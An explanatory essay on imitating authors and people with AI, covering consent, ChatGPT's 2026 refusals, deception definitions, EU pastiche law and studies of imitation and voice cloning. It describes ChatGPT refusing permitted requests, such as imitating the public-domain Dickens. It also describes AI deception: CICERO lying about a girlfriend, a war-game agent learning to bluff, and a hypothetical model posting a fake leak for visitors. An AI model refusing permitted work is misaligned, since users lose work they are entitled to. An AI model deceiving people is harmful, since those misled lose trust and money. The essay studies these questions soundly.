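Hurshman, Voinea and many co-authors, including Nyholm, propose a later framework in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026). It starts from harm and proportionality, and treats consent as one value alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value counts depends on the setting, such as medicine, education, entertainment or remembering the dead. On this approach, the lack of Hemingway's consent might matter little in a classroom but much more in an advertisement for rum.

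A novelist's heirs may own the copyright in the novelist's books and be free to license them, but that doesn't mean the novelist would have agreed to a machine writing more. Similarly, an employer such as a university might own a recorded lecture outright even though the lecturer never agreed to have it shown after their death. Danaher and Nyholm mention controversies at universities in Canada and the UK that kept showing recorded lectures by staff who had died.

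The case for consent weakens after a person dies, but the need for honesty remains and may grow, because the dead can't deny that a work is theirs. Waits could call his friends to say that he wasn't the singer in the commercial. The dealer chose Hemingway partly because he can't tell anyone that he didn't write the café paragraph. If the dealer had claimed to have rediscovered a manuscript by a living author, someone could have exposed the fake by asking the author.

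### ChatGPT stops imitating authors

In July 2026, users found that ChatGPT would no longer write in the style of authors they named. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) dates the change to within a two-week period. On July 15 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots. At that point ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently.

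Among the other chatbots, Google's Gemini imitated living authors without any caveat, while Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so but added remarks about originality. Perplexity refused to imitate living authors and, according to *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026), dead ones as well. Any of these products could presumably imitate an author passably, so the differences reflect what each company had decided to allow.

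When the technology site Ars Technica ran its own tests on July 27, ChatGPT also refused to imitate Dickens and Hemingway, whom it had imitated in the audit. Other journalists soon tried other writers. *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate the fantasy novelist Andrzej Sapkowski and the poet Czesław Miłosz. It also refused when Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in the style of Stephen King, but it agreed to imitate Shakespeare and Marlowe.

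| Author | Died | ChatGPT's response in late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | living | refused |
| Andrzej Sapkowski | living | refused |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | refused |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | refused, citing copyright |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | refused |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | refused |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | refused |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | complied |
| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | complied |

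"Refused" is a little strong, because ChatGPT usually offered something close, such as an original piece full of "small-town dread" in place of an imitation of King. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes a test in which a request for Steinbeck produced an unrequested 750-word story about the Depression, built from his "broader qualities". Hajdari adds that users might still get what they want by describing an author's style without naming the author. In Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, the tester who asked for Christie also received a story with her typical qualities, and concluded that the refusal was more of a disclaimer than a firm refusal to write.

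OpenAI didn't announce the change or answer Ars Technica's request for comment. Its image generator DALL·E 3 already declined to imitate living artists, but the *Model Spec* then in force had no matching rule for text. Park (2026) reported on August 8 in *ChatGPT Now Refuses to Copy Famous Authors’ Writing Styles* that the company had still given no formal explanation. ChatGPT may behave differently by now, since OpenAI could change the rule without announcing it.

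### What the refusals track

Copyright would explain most of the results in the table, but not the one for Dickens, whose books anyone may reprint. Engadget's tester got a reply from ChatGPT that Christie's works "are still under copyright", which is true of most of them, though her earliest novels are now free to copy in the United States. The Next Web inferred that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to all authors still in copyright.

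It also isn't clear why copyright should matter here. US copyright doesn't cover style, so a new mystery in Christie's manner normally doesn't infringe it. An imitation can still infringe if it is "substantially similar" to an existing book, as some of the near-verbatim paraphrases in the Hermes 4 test may have been. Refusing every request that names an author is a crude way to prevent that, but it may appeal to a company fighting several lawsuits by authors. One complaint against OpenAI cites its model's "uncanny ability" to produce text similar to copyrighted work.

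Consent would explain the distinction No Latency found in mid-July between living authors, who were off limits, and dead ones, who weren't. It would also explain the rule for DALL·E 3. It doesn't explain what happened next, because under the seventy years of protection after death that Danaher and Nyholm suggest, Hemingway would be protected until 2031, but Dickens's protection would have ended in 1940. A consent rule would also need some way for authors to give permission. None of the reports mentions one, so King himself would presumably get the same refusal if he asked for help with a chapter in his own style.

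Concern about honesty is the weakest explanation for the refusals. A user who asks for a page of Dickens knows that Dickens isn't writing it, and a later reader is as likely to be fooled by a fake Marlowe as by a fake Hemingway. The substitute stories would also be fairly useful to a forger, since someone who wants to sell a small-town horror story as King's can add his name afterwards. A company worried about deception would do better to ask what the text is for, or to attach a notice to it.

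The most likely explanation is uneven legal caution. OpenAI may have told ChatGPT to avoid imitating authors whose work is still in copyright, and ChatGPT may have been too cautious about Dickens. But the evidence is thin. The audit averaged seven responses per chatbot, the later testers mostly reported a single attempt at each author, and a model can answer the same request differently on different days. ChatGPT's remark about Christie isn't strong evidence of OpenAI's reasons either, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a refusal even if it wasn't given one.

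The refusals mainly affect people who ask openly for an imitation. The teacher who wants a handout headed "after Hemingway, by a language model" has to find another chatbot or describe the style without naming Hemingway. The dealer can do the same and has more reason to make the effort.

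## Whose intention counts when a model writes the imitation

A teacher who wants a handout and a dealer who wants a forgery can send a model the same request for a page in Hemingway's style and get the same page back. The model may have no way of telling which of them is asking.

When a human forges a work, it is usually clear whose intention counts. Van Meegeren both painted *Supper at Emmaus* and passed it off as a Vermeer, so he clearly had the intention to deceive that Wreen's definition requires. When a model writes the imitation, the model may have no intentions. The person who asked for the imitation may have honest intentions, and someone else may use it to deceive people months later.

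One can judge whether a model's imitation is deceptive by what its maker intended, by what false beliefs the system regularly produces regardless of what anyone intended, or by whether a reasonable audience would recognise it as an imitation.

### What the maker meant

Intention is useful for separating deceit from accident, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes, but it is hard to test for in a model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, adds that a deceiver must privately hold an accurate picture of the truth while giving out a false one. It advises researchers who can't show this by experiment to be careful with the word "deception". The accurate picture is easy to establish in an imitation, since a model asked for a page in Hemingway's manner has the information that Hemingway isn't writing it. But nobody can tell from the page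 whether the model is trying to make anyone think otherwise.

The maker's intentions also don't control how the text is later read or used. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) makes a similar point about research on deceptive systems. Once researchers publish a method, others can use it for a different purpose. The paper therefore proposes grading such research by what the method could do, regardless of why it was developed. Likewise, a teacher's good intentions don't help someone who finds the handout without its heading.

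### What the system regularly causes

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without reference to intention, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. One example in the paper is CICERO, Meta's AI for playing the alliance-making board game *Diplomacy*. After a technical failure took CICERO out of a game for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply was false regardless of what was happening inside CICERO, and passing for a human with a girlfriend may have helped it win the other players' trust.

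This definition covers only the systematic production of false beliefs, so the model hasn't deceived anyone if one café paragraph out of millions of harmless imitations ends up in a dealer's shop. But suppose a developer trains a model to match Hemingway's style as closely as possible. The closer the match, the more strangers will take the results for his. That could look like systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of resemblance rather than truth.

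The answer depends on the wording. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues describe the false beliefs as a *means* to the other outcome. Fooling strangers is a consequence of sounding like Hemingway, not a means to it. It would become a means if the developer rewarded the model in training each time a reader mistook its output for Hemingway's own writing. That model would be deceptive, but one that learned the same style from his books would not, even if their paragraphs were equally convincing. Park and colleagues treat deepfakes as a separate problem because it is the people making them who mislead.

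A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also leaves out intention but requires that the system stand to gain from how people respond to the false belief. To distinguish deception from error, the survey proposes checking whether the false signal becomes more likely when it benefits the system, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what people do. A model gains nothing when the dealer sells the café page, so by this definition it hasn't deceived the buyer.

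Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for sorting risks, but finds it too coarse for tracing a deception to its source. When a person uses a model to write something fraudulent, the person intends the deception, not the model, unless the model itself chooses misleading words for their effect. Shkolnikov compares this to handing someone a misleading script to read aloud. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. This criticism seems right. A regulator may reasonably want to know how many people a product misleads, but can't use that number to determine who misled them.

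### A definition that keeps intention

Francis Rhys Ward, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, and three co-authors kept intention and defined it in a way that applies to machines. Their definition of deception has three conditions, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

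1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ;
3. S does not believe φ.

Let S be the dealer, T the buyer, and φ the proposition that Hemingway wrote the café page. The buyer's decision is to pay the price of a genuine Hemingway page.

We can test whether the dealer intends the purchase by supposing the dealer has a guarantee that the buyer will pay that price whatever the dealer says. If the dealer would then be just as happy to sell the page honestly, the dealer was pretending in order to bring about the purchase, and so intended it.

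The second condition is about how the buyer behaves. In this framework, people believe a proposition if they act as though they had observed it was true, and would have acted differently if they had observed it was false. The buyer pays as much as if they had watched Hemingway type the page, and would not have bought it if they had watched a model produce it.

The third condition doesn't require the dealer to think that φ is false. Someone who bought the page in a box of old papers, has no idea who wrote it, and sells it as Hemingway's also meets the condition.

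Since all three conditions refer only to behaviour, a program can check them, at least in a very simple world. Sahbane and colleagues built a small war game in which the goal of an army that is usually strong is to avoid an attack. Without any check, a learning agent playing the army learned to defend even when it was weak, because its opponent would then take it for strong. When a program tested each new strategy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones, the agent learned the best honest strategy.

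A model in the dealer's place would write the same paragraph even if the sale were guaranteed, because it was answering a request and the sale had no bearing on its answer. The first condition therefore fails, and we can conclude this without deciding whether the model has a mind.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

Under the third test, the maker's aims and the system's habits do not matter if a reasonable person would recognise the imitation. In 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union adopted a test of this kind for copyright.

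The case, known as *Pelham II*, is about a sample roughly two seconds long. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took a rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German electronic band Kraftwerk, and looped it through "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the dispute has been in the German courts ever since. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that unauthorised sampling infringes the record producer's rights unless the sample is unrecognisable to the ear (Lacourt, 2026, *CJEU*). But since June 2021 German law has allowed people to use protected works for caricature, parody or pastiche, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice wanted to know what "pastiche" covered.

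The Court of Justice defined pastiche in its ruling of 14 April 2026, which the EU's fundamental rights agency reproduces in *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026). A pastiche evokes one or more existing works, is noticeably different from them, and uses some of their characteristic, protected elements to engage with them in an "artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such". The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The Court held that the pastiche exception isn't a catch-all for creative borrowing. It doesn't cover hidden imitation or plagiarism, according to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026).

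Nobody has to prove what the borrower intended. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the judges, had proposed that a pastiche must be "intended to be recognised as an imitation", according to IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026). The judges instead held that it is enough that a person familiar with the earlier work would recognise the pastiche.

A musician who samples a recording is safe if no listener can recognise the sample, and may now be safe if a knowledgeable listener can recognise what the new song is doing with it. The musician is at risk when people recognise the sample but the song does nothing with it. The Court left the German judges to decide which of these cases applies to "Nur mir". *Music sampling can be lawful but faces limits under EU 'pastiche' rule* (Preiss, 2026) reports that lawyers for both sides welcomed parts of the ruling.

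*Pelham II* decides the scope of a copyright exception and doesn't create a general duty of honesty. The café paragraph needs no exception because it borrows only Hemingway's style, which copyright doesn't protect. The dealer who sells it as Hemingway's work has broken other rules. Someone who hides an imitation of protected material loses a defence to a copyright claim, but the Court didn't rule that such a person deceives anyone.

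The person the Court had in mind might also be a poor judge of forgeries. Someone who knows Kraftwerk's records can hear that "Nur mir" alludes to one of them, but *Supper at Emmaus* fooled Bredius partly because he knew Vermeer's paintings so well. Honesty depends instead on the people likely to come across the work, who need to recognise that the person being imitated didn't make it.

### Can a model's output be a pastiche?

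Before the judgment, a lawyer could object that a model can't intend to refer to another work and so can't produce a pastiche. Andres Guadamuz argues in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche?* that the Court has removed this objection. One of his examples is a picture of Superman as Caspar David Friedrich might have painted him. It would use the red cape and the S-shield but differ from any existing picture of Superman, and anyone who knows the character would recognize the reference. Guadamuz adds that if a court did want to find an intention, the user who typed the request has one.

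Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, agrees that some AI outputs could qualify but notes that the judges didn't explain whose recognition counts when a person makes something with a model, or at what stage. A user may get an image that draws on a protected work they have never seen, and it is odd to say they are in dialogue with that work. Guadamuz doubts that a generic fantasy landscape would qualify, since it doesn't respond to any particular work. Both writers exclude memorised passages that a model repeats, because copying a work doesn't create a dialogue with it.

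The *three-step test* may be a bigger obstacle. It restricts all the exceptions in the EU's copyright directive to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. The Court didn't mention the test in *Pelham II*, but Migliore expects it to become the main limit on AI pastiche, because models can cheaply produce substitutes for the works they imitate. The publisher's AI thriller could fail this test if it borrowed protected elements of the novelist's books, such as a distinctive detective.

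The argument for AI pastiche is fairly strong when one person makes a recognisable joke or tribute, and much weaker when a company sells substitutes in bulk. A great deal will depend on how broadly national courts read the word "dialogue", as Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* observes about sampling.

### The leaked letter

Suppose a football supporter opens a letter-writing app, which a small company has built on a large developer's model. The chairman of her club writes to supporters every month, and she is fond of his sailing metaphors. After a terrible season, she asks the app for a private letter in which he sacks the manager. It begins:

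> Dear Derek, We left harbour in August with a fair wind, and I do not blame you for the weather. But a skipper who has hit the same rock nine times must begin to wonder about his charts.

She shares it in a group chat with five friends, who know where it came from and enjoy it. One of them, Martin, crops out her message and posts the letter publicly under the heading "LEAKED". By evening, thousands of supporters and the manager's mother believe the club has sacked him.

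Martin is the deceiver. He knows the chairman didn't write the letter, and he posted it as a leak so that people would believe it and pass it on. If they would have passed on anything he posted, he would have had no reason to hide that the letter was a joke.

The supporter who asked for the letter deceived nobody. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) distinguishes *contained* impersonation, which a user keeps to themselves, from *uncontained* impersonation, which other people see. Her letter was uncontained once it reached the chat, but it was still honest because all five friends knew it was a joke. She may have been careless if she knew what Martin was like.

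AI developers call the company behind the app the *operator*, meaning a business that builds a product on a model. Bukingolts uses the word for the person who types the request. If the app writes letters of every kind, the company has supplied a tool that Martin misused. If it offered a "leaked letter" template and advertised that nobody would know the difference, it would be counting on readers' mistakes and would share the blame with him. The same goes for the developer, which is one step further from the supporters and knows even less about them.

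Suppose instead that Martin shows the letter to his brother, who takes it for real and posts it in good faith. Just as many supporters are wrong about the manager, but nobody meant to mislead them. Under the intention test this is an accident, and a single accident isn't systematic enough to count as deception for Park and colleagues. The letter fails only the recognisability test, because as posted it carries no sign that the chairman didn't write it. IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) explains that, under *Pelham II*, the public should be able to see the dialogue in the work without looking beyond it, but nearly everything that marked this letter as a joke was in the chat around it.

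Intention is therefore the right test for whether to blame Martin, but a poor guide to how the letter should have looked before he got it. A better guide to that is how a stranger would interpret the letter.

The answer also changes if a model does the posting. Suppose the operator runs a fan site and gives a model control of its social media accounts, with instructions to attract as many visitors as possible. The model writes the letter and posts it as a leak, which brings in visitors. If the model would have been content to post something true had the visitors been guaranteed, it meets Ward's first condition. Shkolnikov's work suggests also comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. A model that wrongly credits letters to the chairman just as often on pages nobody visits is probably making mistakes, while one that does so mainly when it brings in visitors is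 following a strategy. Even then, the operator would still bear responsibility for telling the model to chase visitors.

### What the model could have foreseen

When the model wrote the supporter's letter, it had her request, the app's instructions and whatever it had learned about the chairman. From these it could infer that he was alive, that many people would care about a sacking, and that readers don't expect a private letter to come with a note about its source. So it could have predicted that the letter would be easy to misuse, though not that Martin would misuse it.

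Foreseeing a result is different from intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Alice could still fairly ask him to pay for the car. Some legal definitions of intent include *indirect intent*, which covers almost certain side effects like the loss of the car.

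The leak was much less certain than that, since most joke letters presumably stay among friends. The model can therefore be accused of carelessness at worst, and even that seems harsh for a letter about a skipper hitting the same rock nine times.

The charge would be fairer if the supporter had, for example, asked the model to take out the sailing, put the club's address and a reference number at the top, and add a line begging Derek not to talk to the press. Each change would make the letter less funny and more believable. A model could detect that without any information about who might post the letter.

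A model answering one request usually has no information about what happens to the letter afterwards. Its developer knows that people make such requests in huge numbers, and can follow the news when one of the results fools a radio station, so it can be fairly sure that some letters will be mistaken for real ones, even if it can't predict which. That is a good reason for the developer to decide in advance how its model should write letters from living people and whether to put a heading on them, though a heading is only useful if it's still there after Martin crops the letter.

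## Whether readers can tell, and how much authorship matters to them

The invented example of the leaked letter depends on the assumption that thousands of football supporters would believe a model's imitation of their chairman. Researchers have tested how well models imitate novelists' prose, ordinary people's reviews and emails, and recorded voices. The results at first seem to conflict, because models have beaten trained writers at imitating prize-winning novelists but have mostly failed to pass for people who review kitchen appliances on Amazon.

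### Fifty acclaimed authors

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each author they imitated, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. They then wrote up to 450 words based on the summary, in the author's style. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

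The three prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30 of the authors, all living. They cut each author's books into short passages, had the model describe what happened in each one, and trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left out the passages used in the contest so the model couldn't repeat them.

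Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. To judge quality, they chose the better written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's style and voice.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers chose its excerpt for style about 74% of the time, so the odds of their choosing it were 74 to 26, or roughly 2.8. The odds of their choosing the human excerpt were 26 to 74, or roughly 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, even though they chose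 the AI excerpt only nearly three times as often as the human one. An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything lower favours the human writers.

| AI excerpt from | Readers | Judging | Odds ratio | Chose the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | trained writers | style | 0.16 | about 29% |
| Prompted model | trained writers | quality | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Prompted model | general readers | style | 1.06 | about 51% |
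| Prompted model | general readers | quality | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | trained writers | style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned model | trained writers | quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | general readers | style | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model | general readers | quality | 5.42 | 70% |

(The percentages for prompted models follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.)

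Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. The fine-tuned model won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. How much an author had published made little difference.

The general readers' opinions on style deserve less weight because they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 on style for the prompted models and 0.26 for the fine-tuned ones, while the trained writers scored 0.58 and 0.54. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* analysed the explanations readers gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, often remarking that a passage was "easier to follow", while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. This difference may explain why the general readers agreed less.

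These figures don't measure how many readers would have believed that the named author wrote the excerpt. Readers judging style were given a real passage by, for example, Margaret Atwood and chose the better of two imitations, so the AI excerpt was judged against another imitator's work and not against Atwood's own. Their style judgements were therefore closer to noticing a resemblance than to believing that the author wrote the excerpt.

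In the experiment, software rarely detected fine-tuned imitations. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never flagged a human excerpt. GPTZero, a rival program, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. This is partly because fine-tuning removed habits, such as frequent use of clichés, that had made the prompted excerpts detectable.

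It was also cheap, with a median cost of $81 per author and a range of $25 to $276. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Their manuscript would have been ready to publish, though, whereas a person would still need to shape the model's raw text into a book.

### People with no published books

A thief who imitates a father to get the code to his daughter's front door has the father's old emails to work from, not his complete works. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, ran a test much closer to that situation. They picked the 100 people who wrote most consistently from more than 3,000 Amazon reviewers. They gave each of six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. One prompt was very simple. The other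 specified which features of style to match and banned copying sentences or phrases.

A program judged the imitations by turning each text into a long list of numbers representing its style and measuring the distance between the lists. Two genuine reviews were 0.20 apart on average if the same person wrote them and 0.37 if different people did. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the samples.

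Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples, and they still contained 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches among the reviewers' genuine reviews. Gemini also made small substitutions, such as replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part".

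This is closer to plagiarism than pastiche, so Gemini's score is little evidence of its skill with style. But the thief wouldn't mind the copying, because if the daughter reads a sentence her father really wrote, she has good reason to think he wrote the rest.

The 58 matches show how often people repeat themselves. Most of the other models reused less of the samples than the reviewers reused of their own writing, so they missed the pet phrases that help make a person recognisable. Gupta and Ishihara also found that models did better with people who wrote the same way every time. Having an unusual style didn't make someone reliably easier or harder to imitate.

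*Catch Me If You Can?* covered more kinds of writing, with 400 writers of news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs. It used an earlier group of models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another piece to recreate. Software then compared the imitation with the real piece and classified them as having the same author for about 95 to 97% of the news articles and emails, 50 to 66% of the Reddit posts, and 17 to 21% of the blog posts.

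The high scores for news and email are weaker evidence of successful imitation than they look. When the researchers gave four of the models only the summary, with no samples of the person's writing, the software still matched about 93 to 94% of the news articles and 85% of the emails to the right author, so it must have relied heavily on what the texts were about. The blog scores are better evidence about style. For blogs, adding samples roughly doubled a very low success rate, and supplying more of them, up to ten, made little further difference.

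### Why the novelists were easier

The models' age doesn't explain why they did better with the novelists, because the models Gupta and Ishihara tested around the start of 2026 were newer than any in the contest with the MFA writers.

The amount of material is a likelier explanation. A prompted model has only a few samples of a private individual's writing, but it can also draw on what it learned about a famous author in training. The fine-tuned models had even more material, since they trained on everything the author had published. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) adds that prompting tends to capture "surface markers rather than implicit writing habits". Fine-tuning can capture the habits, but the model may also memorise passages.

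The studies also set different standards for success. Imitations of novelists had to be better than another imitation, while imitations of reviewers had to be about as close to the person's writing as that person's own reviews were to each other. A fine-tuned imitation of a novelist might fail the test used for reviewers, and a prompted imitation of a reviewer might easily beat a human's imitation. So the difference between famous and private people is probably real, but we can't tell from these experiments how large it is.

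Gupta and Ishihara warn that software may also be much harder to fool than a person. Their program compared texts of roughly 700 words, while the daughter has one short email with no capital letters and three exclamation marks after the dog's name. A prompted model copies such surface markers best, and they are probably what she would notice. Neither study used human judges, so we don't know how often someone in her position would be fooled.

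### Cloned voices

Research on voices comes closer to testing deception, because participants judge whether they are hearing the same person. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that had been used to fake President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters in 2024. Each clone needed only the person's recorded answers to two short prompts.

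In the first part of the experiment, 304 listeners, who weren't told that some of the voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when a clone was paired with a real recording of the person it copied. The median was only 11% for two different people with similar voices, so the listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything.

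Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. Even listeners who had been warned about clones therefore missed many of them, and someone equally suspicious on the phone would also hang up on many genuine callers.

Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. They also note that their listeners were concentrating on the voices, which people on the phone often aren't.

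Other studies also find that listeners have trouble telling real speech from fake. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers correctly classified real and fake speech 73% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human, but overall no more often than they did real voices. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't improve their accuracy.

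In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a later and larger test of voice identity, though not an exact repeat. They used interviews and podcasts featuring 100 public figures, cloned the voices with a different commercial system, and collected judgements from 1,290 listeners. The listeners said a clone and a real recording came from the same person only 59% of the time, which looks much worse for the clones than the 2025 result.

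But the listeners also had trouble with real voices. They said "same" 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person from different occasions, and 26% of the time for recordings of two different people. The clones were only ten percentage points less convincing than the real recordings. Barrington's speakers all recorded their clips through the same web application, which may have made real pairs easier to match than clips from two interviews, where a person's voice can sound quite different.

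The listeners in both experiments were mostly judging strangers' voices. Barrington's speakers were members of the public, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't pick the speaker's name from a list of four. People are better at recognising voices they know, as Tang and Groh note, so a daughter might notice something wrong with a clone of her father's voice. She might also trust it more quickly, because she would be expecting to hear him and wouldn't be comparing recordings.

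### What a name does to a judgement

People sometimes infer from blind tests that readers may not care who wrote a text if they enjoy an imitation as much as the real thing. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers couldn't distinguish AI-generated poems from poems by well-known poets, and rated the AI's more highly. More recently, more than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz that compared passages by AI and human writers, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

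To measure how much authorship matters, researchers have to change the name attached to a text without changing the text itself. A blind test can't measure this because it hides who wrote the text. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites an early example from 1991, in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

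Haverals and Martin ran an experiment with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 different ways. They chose 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney dialect. They then gave GPT-4 a plain version of the story and had it rewrite it in each style.

The 556 participants saw Queneau's version beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, which saw either no names, the correct names, or the names swapped.

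| Labels | Chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| none | 55.3% |
| correct | 47.8% |
| swapped | 61.5% |

Readers chose GPT-4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when they thought Queneau had written it than when they knew GPT-4 had. The effect is modest, and readers still chose the AI version nearly half the time when the labels were correct.

Haverals and Martin asked readers which version was better Cockney, for example, and the answer to that shouldn't depend on who wrote it. On this question, the names seem to have biased readers without telling them anything useful. Dutton's argument would justify readers in changing their minds about what a writer had achieved, but Haverals and Martin didn't ask which version was the greater achievement.

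Some of the bias may have favoured Queneau in particular rather than humans in general. His label named a respected author and a translator, while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels and got similar results, but only with AI models as the judges. The neutral-label version would be worth repeating with people, since someone who sells an imitation as Hemingway's relies on his fame as well as on his being human.

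Labels may influence readers less when a text must follow a clear rule, since readers can check that for themselves. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e" completely, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 readers chose GPT-4's version. When GPT-4's version was labeled as Queneau's, only 6 of 33 did. These numbers are too small to prove much.

The AI judges were more biased than the people. Thirteen models did the same task, and the swapped labels made them 34.3 points more likely to choose GPT-4's version. They also changed their reasons to suit the label. In a second study with 14 models, when a judge considered under both sets of labels whether the texts had followed a formal rule, it switched sides about 30% of the time. An editor who uses a model to judge submissions should probably remove the names first.

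*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* describes interviews with 21 of the MFA writers in Chakrabarty's contest after they learned that a model had written passages they preferred. Some questioned what they had meant by good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to think that the purpose of writing was more in the process and the writer's intentions than in the beauty of the result. This view may partly be a defence of their profession, but it resembles Smith's reaction to the speeded-up Liszt, since they had been admiring a writer's choices and then learned that no writer had made them.

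Authorship matters to readers, but how much depends on what they are judging. The Queneau exercises were short, comic and impersonal. A false name would presumably matter much more on a memoir or a letter from a father, but these experiments didn't test either. Chakrabarty and colleagues also didn't test whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned models' excerpts after learning that AI wrote them. They point out that even readers who would rather have a human author might buy the AI book if it were cheap enough.

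### The experiment still missing

These results show that an ordinary forger can make convincing imitations. Someone with an author's e-books and about $81 can produce short passages that trained writers judge closer to the author's style than another trained writer's attempt. Detection software usually misses these passages. Someone with two short recordings of a person can produce a voice that most strangers will match to that person. The evidence on imitating private people's prose is weaker and mostly concerns what fools software.

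But almost all the participants had something to compare the imitation with, and a researcher asked all of them about it. People usually read a paragraph online or in a message without a second version beside it or anyone asking who wrote it, and they may not think about the author at all. The listeners who judged pairs of voices without knowing that any were artificial came closest to an ordinary audience, but even they had instructions to think about who was speaking.

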